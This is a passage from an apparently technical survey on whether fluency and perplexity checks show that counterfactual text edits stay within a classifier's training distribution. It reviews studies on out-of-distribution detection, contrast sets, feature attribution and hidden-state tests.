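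One of Pope and Fern's experiments suggests that such patterns affect classifiers. CLOSS uses part of a language model to suggest replacement words, and they retrained that part on the reviews they were going to edit. Without the retraining, perplexity on film reviews rose only slightly, from 98.9 to 102, but CLOSS failed to change the BERT classifier's label for 7.5% of reviews, up from 4.1%. They believe that retraining led CLOSS to choose words more typical of the dataset, to which the classifier was more sensitive.

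On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, CLOSS could often change the label from yes to no by replacing a few words that the question and the passage shared. This suggests that the classifier relied heavily on overlapping words. A rater could see which words had changed, but rating the text's naturalness wouldn't reveal that reliance.

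## What a fluency score says about the studied model's distribution

An edited text can pass every check described so far and still be unlike the studied model's training data. Fluency ratings depend on what the reader has read or what the scoring model was trained on, which is rarely the same text the studied model was trained on.

### What "in distribution" means

A model's training data are a sample from some source, such as the reviews people post on a film website. The source has a probability distribution $p$, which gives the chance of each possible text and label. A new text is in distribution if it comes from the same source.

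Taken literally, this rules out every edited text, because edited texts come from an editor. It is more useful to ask how easily anyone could tell a set of edits from fresh texts from the source. If $q$ is the distribution of the edits, the total variation distance answers this:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. If a text is equally likely to be an edit or a fresh text, the best possible guesser can tell which it is with probability (1 + TV) / 2. A classifier that guesses right 75% of the time therefore shows, apart from sampling error, that the distance is at least 0.5.

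This measure doesn't apply to a single text. A researcher could call a text unusual if it lies outside a region that holds 95% of the probability, but would have to justify the choice of region. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions hold 95%. A ceiling on perplexity selects the one made up of the most predictable texts.

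A fine-tuned classifier has two training distributions. If RoBERTa is pretrained on general English and then fine-tuned on film reviews, a news report may resemble the pretraining data but be out of distribution for the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data usually matter more for a concept effect, because the classifier learned from them which words go with which label. Researchers often have these data, so they can compare their edits with them.

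Developers of large commercial models usually don't disclose their training data, so researchers can't sample new texts from it for comparison. The data is also so broad that almost any fluent English will resemble something in it. Researchers therefore have to ask how common a given kind of text was in training, which they can only estimate indirectly.

### Where the inference can fail

The inference from "fluent" to "in distribution" can break down in several ways:

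- **The scoring model learned from other data.** A routine clinical note may be improbable under GPT-2 and entirely familiar to a classifier trained on clinical notes.
- **A probable text need not be typical.** Bland or repetitive text can have a lower perplexity than almost anything in the training data.
- **An edit can break a correlation in the training data.** Every sentence may stay natural while the combination becomes rare.
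- **Texts that look alike to readers can be far apart inside the model.** A classifier converts a text into a list of numbers before it chooses a label. Changing one word that strongly predicted the label in training may alter those numbers more than rewriting a whole paragraph of plot summary.

Broken correlations are the hardest of these to notice. For example, in a set of 1,000 invented film reviews, most horror films might get bad reviews and most romances good ones. If an editor reverses the sentiment of every review, the correlation between genre and sentiment also reverses.

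| Kind of review | Originals | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Horror, negative | 450 | 50 |
| Horror, positive | 50 | 450 |
| Romance, positive | 450 | 50 |
| Romance, negative | 50 | 450 |

The originals and the edits are each half horror and half positive. But a classifier that uses only genre would label 90% of the originals and 10% of the edits correctly, so the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 0.8.

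Perplexity would hardly change. Even a scoring model that had learned the correlation perfectly would assign a positive horror review one-ninth the probability of a negative one, which would raise perplexity by only 1% in a review of 230 tokens. One original horror review in ten was positive, so no single edit is very strange, and the shift is obvious only in the whole set.

### How well perplexity detects unfamiliar text

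Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested perplexity directly as a detector. They first divide the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features $\phi_s$, such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review, are related to the label $y$. Background features $\phi_b$, such as whether the review concerns a film or a book, are not:

$$p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s)$$

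A background shift mainly changes $\phi_b$, as when a film-review classifier receives book reviews. A semantic shift mainly changes $\phi_s$, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

They compared two detectors:

- **Perplexity.** They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on the classifier's training texts. A higher perplexity counts as more unusual.
- **Confidence.** They fine-tuned RoBERTa to do the task itself. A lower probability for its preferred label counts as more unusual.

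Confidence should barely change when the background features shift. If the background and semantic features are independent, Bayes' rule makes $p(y \mid x)$ proportional to $p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$, which doesn't depend on the background. Perplexity depends on both groups of features, so a large but irrelevant background can hide a change in the semantic features. A simulation with 200 artificial features showed the expected pattern.

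The next table gives results on real text. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random outside text as more unusual than a random text from the training source; guessing would give 50%. MNLI and RTE, like SNLI, are sets of sentence pairs.

| Training source | Outside texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | IMDB (full film reviews) | 97.9% | 66.2% | −1.8 points |
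| SST-2 | Yelp (business reviews) | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |
| News, five most frequent topics | News, 36 other topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | – |
| Wikipedia, four topics | Wikipedia, ten other topics | 75.4% | 88.8% | – |

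Perplexity was the better detector for 11 of the 12 background shifts that Arora and colleagues tested, seven of which are in the table. Confidence was better for both semantic shifts, which are in the last two rows.

The results also show that a model can be accurate on text that fails the check. Perplexity almost perfectly separated Yelp reviews from SST-2 sentences, yet the classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp. Across all 12 background shifts, the correlation between perplexity's AUROC and the change in accuracy is −0.29, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few pairs. However, the measured concept effect can change even when accuracy doesn't, because a classifier can keep choosing the right label while its probabilities change.

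### Why an unadapted GPT-2 is a weaker detector

These experiments used GPT-2 fine-tuned on the classifier's training texts. Counterfactual studies usually skip the fine-tuning and use GPT-2 as released. Arora and colleagues didn't test the released version, but simple algebra shows what is lost without fine-tuning.

Suppose a fixed scoring model gives each text a perplexity $s$, whichever classifier is under study. Take texts $a$ from source A and $b$ from source B. Ignoring ties, the AUROC for detecting B as foreign to A and the AUROC for detecting A as foreign to B must add up to 1:

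$$P\left(s(b) > s(a)\right) + P\left(s(a) > s(b)\right) = 1$$

If GPT-2 without fine-tuning detected IMDB reviews as foreign to SST-2 97.9% of the time, it would detect SST-2 sentences as foreign to IMDB only 2.1% of the time. With fine-tuning, the figures were 97.9% and 96.9%. The 12 background shifts are six pairs of sources, each tested in both directions. On the same texts, any fixed scoring model would average exactly 50% across the 12 shifts, while the fine-tuned models averaged 88%.

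This limitation applies when only high perplexity counts as unusual. The two-sided check described earlier can do better if its thresholds come from the classifier's training texts, because it then uses some information about the source.

Averaging over tokens matters here too. When Arora and colleagues tried the total log-probability, it failed almost completely to detect SST-2 sentences as foreign to IMDB, because short texts have higher total probabilities than long ones.

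### Edits that perplexity doesn't detect

One of Arora and colleagues' tests used counterfactual text from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 IMDB reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

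With the full IMDB dataset as the training source, the AUROC for detecting these edits was 53.5% for perplexity and 63.7% for confidence. If log-perplexities follow bell curves of equal width, 53.5% means the averages for edited and unedited reviews differ by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. A perplexity ceiling that caught 95% of the edits would also reject 93% of unedited reviews.

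The two sets differ more than this suggests. A simple word-based classifier trained on examples of both told them apart with 77.5% accuracy. Length may have helped it, since Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews, but the sets clearly differed in a way that perplexity did not detect.

A perplexity ratio would detect smaller changes in predictability, but it wouldn't show whether the edit created a combination rare in the classifier's training data.

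Arora and colleagues also used sets of sentence pairs designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses, with MNLI as the training source. The informed classifier in the table is again the simple one trained on examples from both sets.

| How the pairs differ from ordinary ones | Perplexity | Confidence | Informed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences that share most of their words | 98.3% | 55.0% | 100.0% |
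| One misspelt word | 43.9% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| "and false is not true" added | 44.5% | 60.5% | 99.9% |
| "and true is true" added once | 42.4% | 61.7% | 99.8% |
| "and true is true" added five times | 19.6% | 51.6% | 100.0% |
| Numerical reasoning | 27.5% | 75.8% | 99.7% |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 4.5% | 55.3% | 97.3% |

Perplexity did worse than guessing in every row but the first. An AUROC of 4.5% means that the altered pairs nearly always had lower perplexity than ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the second sentence of an altered pair repeating most of the first. The AUROC for confidence mostly stayed near 50%, which they attribute to classifiers being overconfident when a misleading cue from training is still present.

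The misspelling test compares unrelated pairs, and one misspelling adds little to the already large differences between them. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-2 fails to react to a misspelt word.

### Fluent edits that lower accuracy

The reviews from Kaushik and colleagues also show that text can pass a fluency check and still be unfamiliar to the model. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on either 1,707 original reviews or the edited versions of those reviews, then tested each classifier on both kinds. The classifiers included an SVM (support vector machine), which adds up weighted word counts, and a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that they trained from scratch.

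| Classifier | Trained on originals: accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Trained on edits: accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than chance on the edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell much less. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining on a larger body of text may have helped, because the misleading patterns in the reviews may not have held in that text.

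In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers write contrast sets for ten datasets they knew well, often ones they had created. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct label. The researchers didn't consult a model while editing, so that the sets wouldn't target the quirks of any one model.

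BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test that involves arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

The edits might have been harder or less clear. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody judging their own edits. Their accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, falling from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, another reading-comprehension test, they lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so difficulty could explain part of the model's drop.

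*CEval*'s human-edited film reviews probably come from these two collections, since each has a set of 488. The reviews had lower average GPT-2 perplexities than MiCE's edits. A perplexity ceiling high enough to accept most of MiCE's edits would therefore also accept most of these reviews, even though classifiers lose accuracy on them.

### A shifted distribution or the wrong cues?

The edited reviews come from a different distribution. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time. By the formula above, the total variation distance is at least about 0.55. Accuracy also drops when a classifier is trained on either set and tested on the other. The SVM trained on edited reviews got only 58.3% of the originals right, though it should have done well on them if the edits were merely harder.

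The evidence that the classifiers relied on the wrong cues is equally good. In linear classifiers trained on the original reviews, "horror" was a strong sign of a negative review and "romantic" of a positive one. The editors left such words in place, so in the edited reviews these words pointed to the wrong label.

These explanations are compatible. A classifier can rely on genre without losing accuracy as long as genre correlates with sentiment, and the edits expose this reliance by breaking the correlation. Calling genre a wrong cue also requires a judgement from outside the data, because ordinary training treats any word that predicts the label as useful. Kaushik and colleagues base their judgement on causation, since changing a film's genre wouldn't in itself change whether the reviewer liked it.

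Gardner and colleagues put more weight on the cues. They describe their edits as filling "systematic gaps" in the test data, meaning kinds of example that the task should include but the collection process missed. On this view, the edits belong to the distribution the dataset's creators intended, and the collected data are a distorted sample of it. A positive horror review can therefore belong to the task's distribution even if it is out of distribution for the collected data.

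The way a classifier combines its cues affects whether an unusual combination of words distorts the estimate of a concept effect. Suppose a classifier adds up scores for separate words, with −1.5 for "horror", −1 for "dull" and +1 for "gripping". Changing "dull" to "gripping" in a horror review raises the score from −2.5 to −0.5. The classifier still labels the review negative, which is now wrong, but the score rises by 2, as it would in any other review, so the unusual combination doesn't distort the effect on the score. A neural network can react differently to "gripping" when it appears near "horror", and a combination that was rare in training may then give an unreliable estimate. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a classifier scores words separately or lets one word change the effect of another.

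The editor may also have left evidence for the old label in place. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) models an edit as a shift in a text's features. An ideal edit changes every feature that truly bears on the label and no others, but the paper argues that workers who follow simple patterns may change only a few of the relevant features. For example, a review could gain the word "superb" and still say that the viewer left halfway through. Human accuracy was 93.9% on Gardner and colleagues' film reviews, which suggests that this wasn't common there, but automatic edits may be less thorough.

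### Why probability scores miss unusual inputs

Using a model trained on the right data doesn't remove every problem, as the earlier example of the image model and the house numbers showed. In that example, from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new photographs of them, but only 2.39 for house numbers. An image has 3,072 such values, so house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image. A model trained on house numbers did not encode animals and vehicles in fewer bits than house numbers.

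They explain the pattern partly by how much each kind of data varies. Suppose a model has learned that values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average loss on data with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ is:

$$\text{average loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$$

The model's loss is 1.42 on data like its training data and 1.04 on outside data with half the spread, so it assigns the outside data a higher likelihood. If it had been trained on the narrow data instead, its loss would be 0.73 on those and 2.23 on the wide data, which would make the wide data easy to detect as outside data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise notes that models are especially prone to assigning outside data higher likelihoods when those data are simpler than the training data.

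Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found another cause in genetic sequences. They trained a language model on DNA from known bacteria and used its probabilities to detect bacteria from other classes, with an AUROC of only 62.6%. The probabilities depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C, a general property that is weak evidence of whether the sequence's distinctive patterns resemble those in the training data.

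Their remedy, which also introduced the split into background and semantic features that Arora and colleagues adapted, is to subtract the score of a background model:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model trained on the normal data, and $p_{\theta_0}$ is a similar model trained on copies of that data with random changes, usually in 10% to 20% of positions. Those changes destroy the distinctive patterns but preserve general properties, so the subtraction roughly cancels the background. SLOR has the same form but uses single-word frequencies as its background model and also divides by length.

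A researcher could apply the idea to edits by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the classifier's training texts, then subtracting the edited text's log-probability under the original GPT-2 from its log-probability under the fine-tuned model. The numbers below are invented.

| Edited sentence | Fine-tuned on restaurant reviews | Original GPT-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a rare dish | −40 | −52 | +12 |
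| Reports on a committee meeting | −38 | −30 | −8 |

Both models give the committee sentence a higher probability than the sentence about the dish, but the difference between their scores correctly shows that the dish sentence is more typical of restaurant reviews.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) provides some support from the detection of AI-written text, where raw likelihood wrongly flags informal human writing. The AUROC for this error fell from 0.78 to 0.51 when the score also accounted for how predictable human text would be, but the correction made the detector worse at recognising text from different generators. The paper also describes predictability under a reference model as a lossy proxy for typicality.

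Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model of the training distribution wouldn't be enough. For continuous data such as images, a probability density depends on the scale of measurement. If a reversible function $f$ converts $x$ to new units, the density becomes:

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose point A has a density of 1 and point B a density of 0.5. Converting to a scale that is stretched fourfold around A and unchanged around B lowers A's density to 0.25. B now looks more ordinary than A, although the data are the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable conversion can produce almost any ranking of the points.

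The proof doesn't carry over directly to text, but a similar problem arises in deciding which texts count as the same, because a perplexity score depends on the exact string rather than the message. Suppose 10% of diners say they liked the food, in 1,000 equally common wordings, and 1% say "Would not recommend", always in those words. Each wording of the praise has a probability of 0.01%, so "Would not recommend" is 100 times more probable than any one of them, even though its message is rarer.

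Le Lan and Dinh find ratios between two models more promising because a change of units cancels out, but using a ratio requires specifying what unusual texts would look like. For edits, a sample from the editing method can show this, so a classifier trained to separate edits from originals can find differences that perplexity misses.

### Recent results with large language models

For large models, the most encouraging evidence comes from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which studied how well internal signs of truthfulness hold up when a statement takes a less familiar form. Because training data are usually unavailable, the paper uses a statement's perplexity to estimate how far out of distribution it is. It checked this estimate on OLMo, whose training collection, Dolma, can be inspected. OLMo's perplexities correlated highly with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in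 Dolma, and the paper's conclusions held when it used those counts instead of perplexity.

This supports using a model's own perplexity, but it is weaker evidence for using GPT-2's perplexity as a guide to another model. Counts of short word sequences also wouldn't reveal an unusual combination of two familiar passages, such as warm praise followed by a score of 4/10.

*AP-OOD* (2026), which introduces a method of the same name, gives less favourable results for a small model's own perplexity. Pythia-160M was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the task was to detect texts from five other sources. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's internal representation is from those of the training texts.

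| Outside texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4Chan | 65.1% | 35.3% | 88.0% |
| Reports | 48.3% | 54.7% | 68.1% |
| Covid | 89.5% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Clinical | 85.9% | 75.7% | 86.4% |
| Twitter | 99.2% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Average | 77.6% | 67.8% | 86.7% |

Perplexity was the second-best of five methods on average, but no better than guessing on the reports, possibly because the Pile contains similar documents, in which case the reports were never far out of distribution. Perplexity and distance inside a model can also disagree. For 4Chan, perplexity suggests that the posts are somewhat unusual, while distance suggests that they are more ordinary than the training texts. All five sources differ from the Pile far more than an edited review differs from its original.

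In *CEval*, LLaMA-2's edits had lower GPT-2 perplexity than human edits. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports the same pattern for machine-written text in general and attributes it to overlap in training data. Such edits may easily pass a GPT-2 screen even when the classifier being studied was fine-tuned only on human-written reviews.

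## Testing fluent edits on the studied model itself

Researchers can look for problems in the studied model itself rather than rely on a scoring model trained on other text. Most experiments of this kind concern feature attribution, which estimates how much each word matters to a prediction, often by removing the word and measuring how much the prediction changes. The removal can be crude, such as deleting the word, or fluent, such as having BERT replace it with another word. The results are also relevant to concept edits, although most of these experiments remove words rather than change a concept.

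### How an unfamiliar input distorts an explanation

Hase and colleagues worry that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs are distorted by chance factors, such as the random seed, and by the model's prior (its tendencies before training).

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask marker, which stands for a hidden word, and subtracts the classifier's output for the marker from its output for the word. The same marker output is used for every word, but the classifier never saw the marker during fine-tuning. If two training runs both give "gripping" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the marker 0.50 and the other 0.90, the importance of "gripping" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about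 the word.

Hase and colleagues also have evidence that familiarity changes the size of measured effects. They compared normal classifiers with ones that had also trained on texts with most words missing, using a random search to find the words whose removal most reduced a classifier's confidence in its original answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, removing those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points for the normal classifiers and 31.6 points for the others.

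Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. The second group had practised answering from fragments, so they may have learned to cope with missing words.

### Masks compared with words from BERT

To find out which kind of removal is least disruptive, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of SNLI and SST-2. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, in five ways:

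- deleting the tokens
- replacing them with the mask marker
- blocking the classifier's attention to them
- replacing their numerical representations with zeros
- filling the gaps with a masked language model and averaging the classifier's predictions over ten sampled completions.

Accuracy served as a proxy for how familiar the edited text was to the model. The mask marker and blocked attention gave the highest accuracy. Using zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than the marker with BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocked attention with RoBERTa. Filling the gaps produced the most fluent text but was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method.

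That last result is weak evidence that the filled texts were unfamiliar, because Hase and colleagues judged every prediction against the original text's label. If "gripping" is removed from "The plot was gripping", the language model might choose a negative word in 60% of its samples. A classifier that labelled every completion correctly, with full confidence, would then give "negative" an average probability of 0.6. The proxy counts this as an error because the original label is positive, even though every completed text is ordinary. A mask marker adds no new opinion, so the classifier can still use whatever clues remain. When 80% of the tokens are missing, the completed text may have little to do with the original.

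The methods also differed in the number of predictions per text, according to the supplement to Hase and colleagues' paper. For the other four methods, the researchers removed ten random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction. Filling gaps was too slow for this, so they used one set. If a two-way classifier is right about a particular text 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote of ten is right about 90% of the time (counting ties as half). But voting lowers accuracy on texts the classifier usually gets wrong, so its overall effect here is uncertain.

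A fairer test would have readers relabel a sample of the filled texts and then measure accuracy against the new labels. The comparisons among the other four methods are sounder because none of those methods adds content and all used the vote.

Training on incomplete texts mattered much more than the choice of method. It raised the accuracy of BERT classifiers on incomplete SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the four methods tested. Some of this gain is expected because the extra training taught the classifiers to recover the original label from fragments. Researchers could similarly add correctly labelled concept edits to the training data, but they would then be studying a different model.

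### Why predictable words seem unimportant

In 2020, Siwon Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalisation, a fluent form of attribution. It compares the model's original prediction with its average prediction when a word is replaced with BERT's suggestions. In *Double Trouble* (2021), Pham, Bui and colleagues tested whether this works better than deleting the word.

They first found a problem with a common way of testing attributions. The test removes the supposedly most important words, up to 20% of the text, and records how much of the classifier's confidence remains. A lower figure is better, but it depends on how the test removes the words:

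| Dataset | How the test removes words | Attribution by deletion | Attribution by BERT replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| SST-2 | BERT replacement | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| SNLI | Deletion | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| SNLI | BERT replacement | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each attribution method outperforms the others when the test edits the text the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues used the BERT version of the test, so their conclusion that BERT replacement was better is unreliable.

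Pham and colleagues then used tests that favour neither method so directly. In one, they removed the top-ranked words from the SST-2 training and test reviews, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. A larger fall means the ranking was better at identifying useful words. With 10% of words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for deletion rankings and 76.2% for BERT rankings, a statistically significant advantage for deletion. The other five comparisons showed no significant difference. Deletion rankings also agreed better overall with the words that people had marked as important. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence that replacing words with BERT gives better explanations than deleting them.

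One reason is that deleting a single word lowers accuracy only slightly, which leaves little room for a more fluent edit to do better. On three datasets, deletion lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while BERT replacement lowered it by 0.2 to 4.9.

The other reason is mathematical. Let $\rho$ be BERT's probability for the original word, $f(x)$ the classifier's output for the original text, and $\bar{f}$ its average output for the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. The difference that input marginalisation measures is:

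$$f(x) - \left[\rho f(x) + (1-\rho)\bar{f}\right] = (1-\rho)\left[f(x)-\bar{f}\right]$$

Because $f$ is a probability, the difference can't exceed $1-\rho$. In "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so replacing it can change the average output by at most 0.0003. When Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer, the word's importance stayed near zero, so we can learn almost nothing from the score about how the classifier uses "hot".

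Such words are common. BERT's first choice was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases, with an average probability above 0.8, which limits the difference in the classifier's probability to about 0.19. Input marginalisation reports log-odds, where the difference can be much larger if the classifier is nearly certain.

A near-zero score can correctly measure how much a word adds to what the context already implies, but it doesn't show how the classifier would respond if the word were different. The same problem could affect concept edits. If a review complains about a slow, rude waiter and someone blanks out "rude", a language model will probably fill the blank with another complaint. Averaging over its replacements would make the effect of the waiter's behaviour look small. Telling the editor which concept value to write avoids this, but a strict likelihood filter can bring the problem back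 by rejecting compliments as improbable.

Fluent replacement was more useful when many words were missing. LIME, another attribution method, creates many copies of a text with about half the words deleted and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. These deletions lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with BERT improved LIME's rankings. Deleting the top-ranked 30% of words and retraining the classifier left accuracy at 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. The improved rankings did not match people's choices of important words any better. A single awkward word in an edit may therefore matter less than people usually assume when they screen for fluency, although a word chosen to fool the classifier can still have a large effect.

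### The studied model's own likelihood

BERT learned to handle mask markers during pretraining, but most models that predict the next word did not. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that fluent edits are therefore necessary for such models. They use an attribution method to choose important words, then have a second language model rewrite those words to change the studied model's answer. They consider the attribution better when the second model has to rewrite fewer words.

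Their check for unfamiliar text uses the studied model's own probabilities:

1. Compute the model's negative log-likelihood for 200 original texts. A higher value means that the model finds a text less predictable.
2. Take the 99th percentile of those values as a limit.
3. Score the edited texts with the same model and count how many exceed the limit.

They compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2b. One was the released version that Google had trained to follow instructions. The other was the raw language model, which they fine-tuned on the classification task. The table shows the share of SST-2 edits that exceeded the limit when they used an attribution method based on erasing words to choose what to replace, averaged over edits that replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens.

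| What replaced the words | Released model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Text from Pythia-2.8B | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Text from GPT-J | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 32.8% | 2.3% |
| Nothing (attention blocked) | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| Mask marker | 93.3% | 0.5% |
| Unknown-word marker | 97.3% | 1.8% |

This is good evidence for fluent replacements on the released model. The check has to use the actual edits, because the share of texts with deletions that exceeded the limit ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on which attribution method chose the words.

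The fine-tuned model flags almost no text, even when it is full of mask markers. With some attribution methods, the rate for mask markers was 0.0%, below the 1% or so of originals that exceed the limit by construction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as robustness, and cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style. But fine-tuning for classification doesn't train a model to predict the text of a review, so its likelihoods may have become uninformative. The limit could then be high enough for any text to pass. A researcher can test this by scoring deliberately scrambled reviews. If those also pass, passing gives no information about the edits.

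They also compared how different replacements ranked the attribution methods. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacements gave similar rankings. For the released model, only the three language-model editors agreed with one another, which the researchers attribute to unfamiliar text from the other methods. Part of that agreement may have come from the editors' similar training. The attribution methods also had little effect on the released model to begin with. On SST-2, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor, the best method required masking 40.8% of tokens on average, compared with 44.8% for words chosen at random. (The search stopped at 50% even if the answer hadn't changed.)

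Concept edits should have a lower limit on perplexity as well as an upper one, since unusually predictable text is also suspect. The perplexity check is least useful when the studied model wrote the edits, because it tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability.

### Distance between hidden states

A classifier such as RoBERTa doesn't assign a probability to a whole text, but researchers can compare its hidden states for edited texts with those for ordinary ones. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

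Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this for texts with masked words. They adapted MaSF, a test from image recognition:

1. Run held-out texts through the classifier and record how each number in the hidden states is distributed.
2. Run a test text through it and turn each of its numbers into a p-value, which is small if the number is extreme compared with the held-out texts.
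3. Combine these into one p-value for the text.
4. Combine the p-values of all the texts into one for the whole set.

The last step uses Simes's method, which sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and computes:

$$p_{\text{set}} = \min_i\left(\frac{m\,p_{(i)}}{i}\right)$$

For five texts with p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 5 × 0.004 = 0.02. The test would reject the whole set at the usual 5% level, largely because of one text. Researchers therefore also need the individual p-values to tell which edits are unusual.

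Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa either normally or with random masking in half of each training batch. They masked the held-out texts the same way as the training texts. Across their datasets, masked test texts passed consistently only when the model had been fine-tuned with masking.

Two exceptions show that the result depends on the dataset. On BoolQ, masked texts also passed the test after normal fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small to make RoBERTa forget the mask marker. On a set of artificial reading puzzles, fully masked texts failed even after training with masks, although the model's accuracy on them was as high as possible. The held-out set contained few fully masked texts, so the test had little to compare them with.

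They also point out that a pass cannot prove that texts are in distribution. It only means that the test found too little evidence of a difference, which is more likely with a weak test or a small sample.

MaSF's separate p-values could also miss an unusual combination of normal values. Suppose one hidden value rises for romances and another for positive reviews, and in training they have a correlation of 0.8. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A positive romance might have the values (1.5, 1.5) and a positive horror review (−1.5, 1.5). None of these numbers is extreme on its own. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

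$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the text's hidden state, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the hidden states of the training texts. The distance is 1.6 for the romance and 4.7 for the horror review. If the hidden state's two values follow a joint normal distribution, 95% of training texts lie within a distance of 2.4, so this check would flag the horror review.

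The distance also needs a suitable comparison group. An edit that makes a review positive should move its hidden state, so researchers should compare the edited review with original positive reviews. Even then, the distance may be unreliable, since it did worse than perplexity at detecting foreign text in the Pythia-160M experiments described earlier.

### Training a detector on the hidden states

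Researchers can also train a simple classifier to tell the studied model's hidden states for edited texts from those for originals. They leave the model unchanged, train the classifier on some pairs of texts and test it on others. Both versions of a text have to be in the same set, because otherwise the classifier might learn to recognise a particular review's plot.

If every edit turns a negative review into a positive one, the detector can identify the edits by their sentiment. Editing in both directions prevents this, because the originals and edits then contain the same mix of positive and negative reviews. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT detector, described earlier, took the text itself as input, so it doesn't show how much the originals and edits differed in another classifier's internal representations.

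A detector's high accuracy doesn't prove that the difference it finds affects the studied model's output. Suppose that model computes its final score from three hidden values with weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.1. If editing shifts those values by 0, 2 and 0.5 on average, a detector could easily identify the edits from the second value. But the score would change by only 0.05 on average, because the second value has a weight of zero. Researchers can calculate this effect directly at the last layer, but earlier layers combine their values in more complicated ways.

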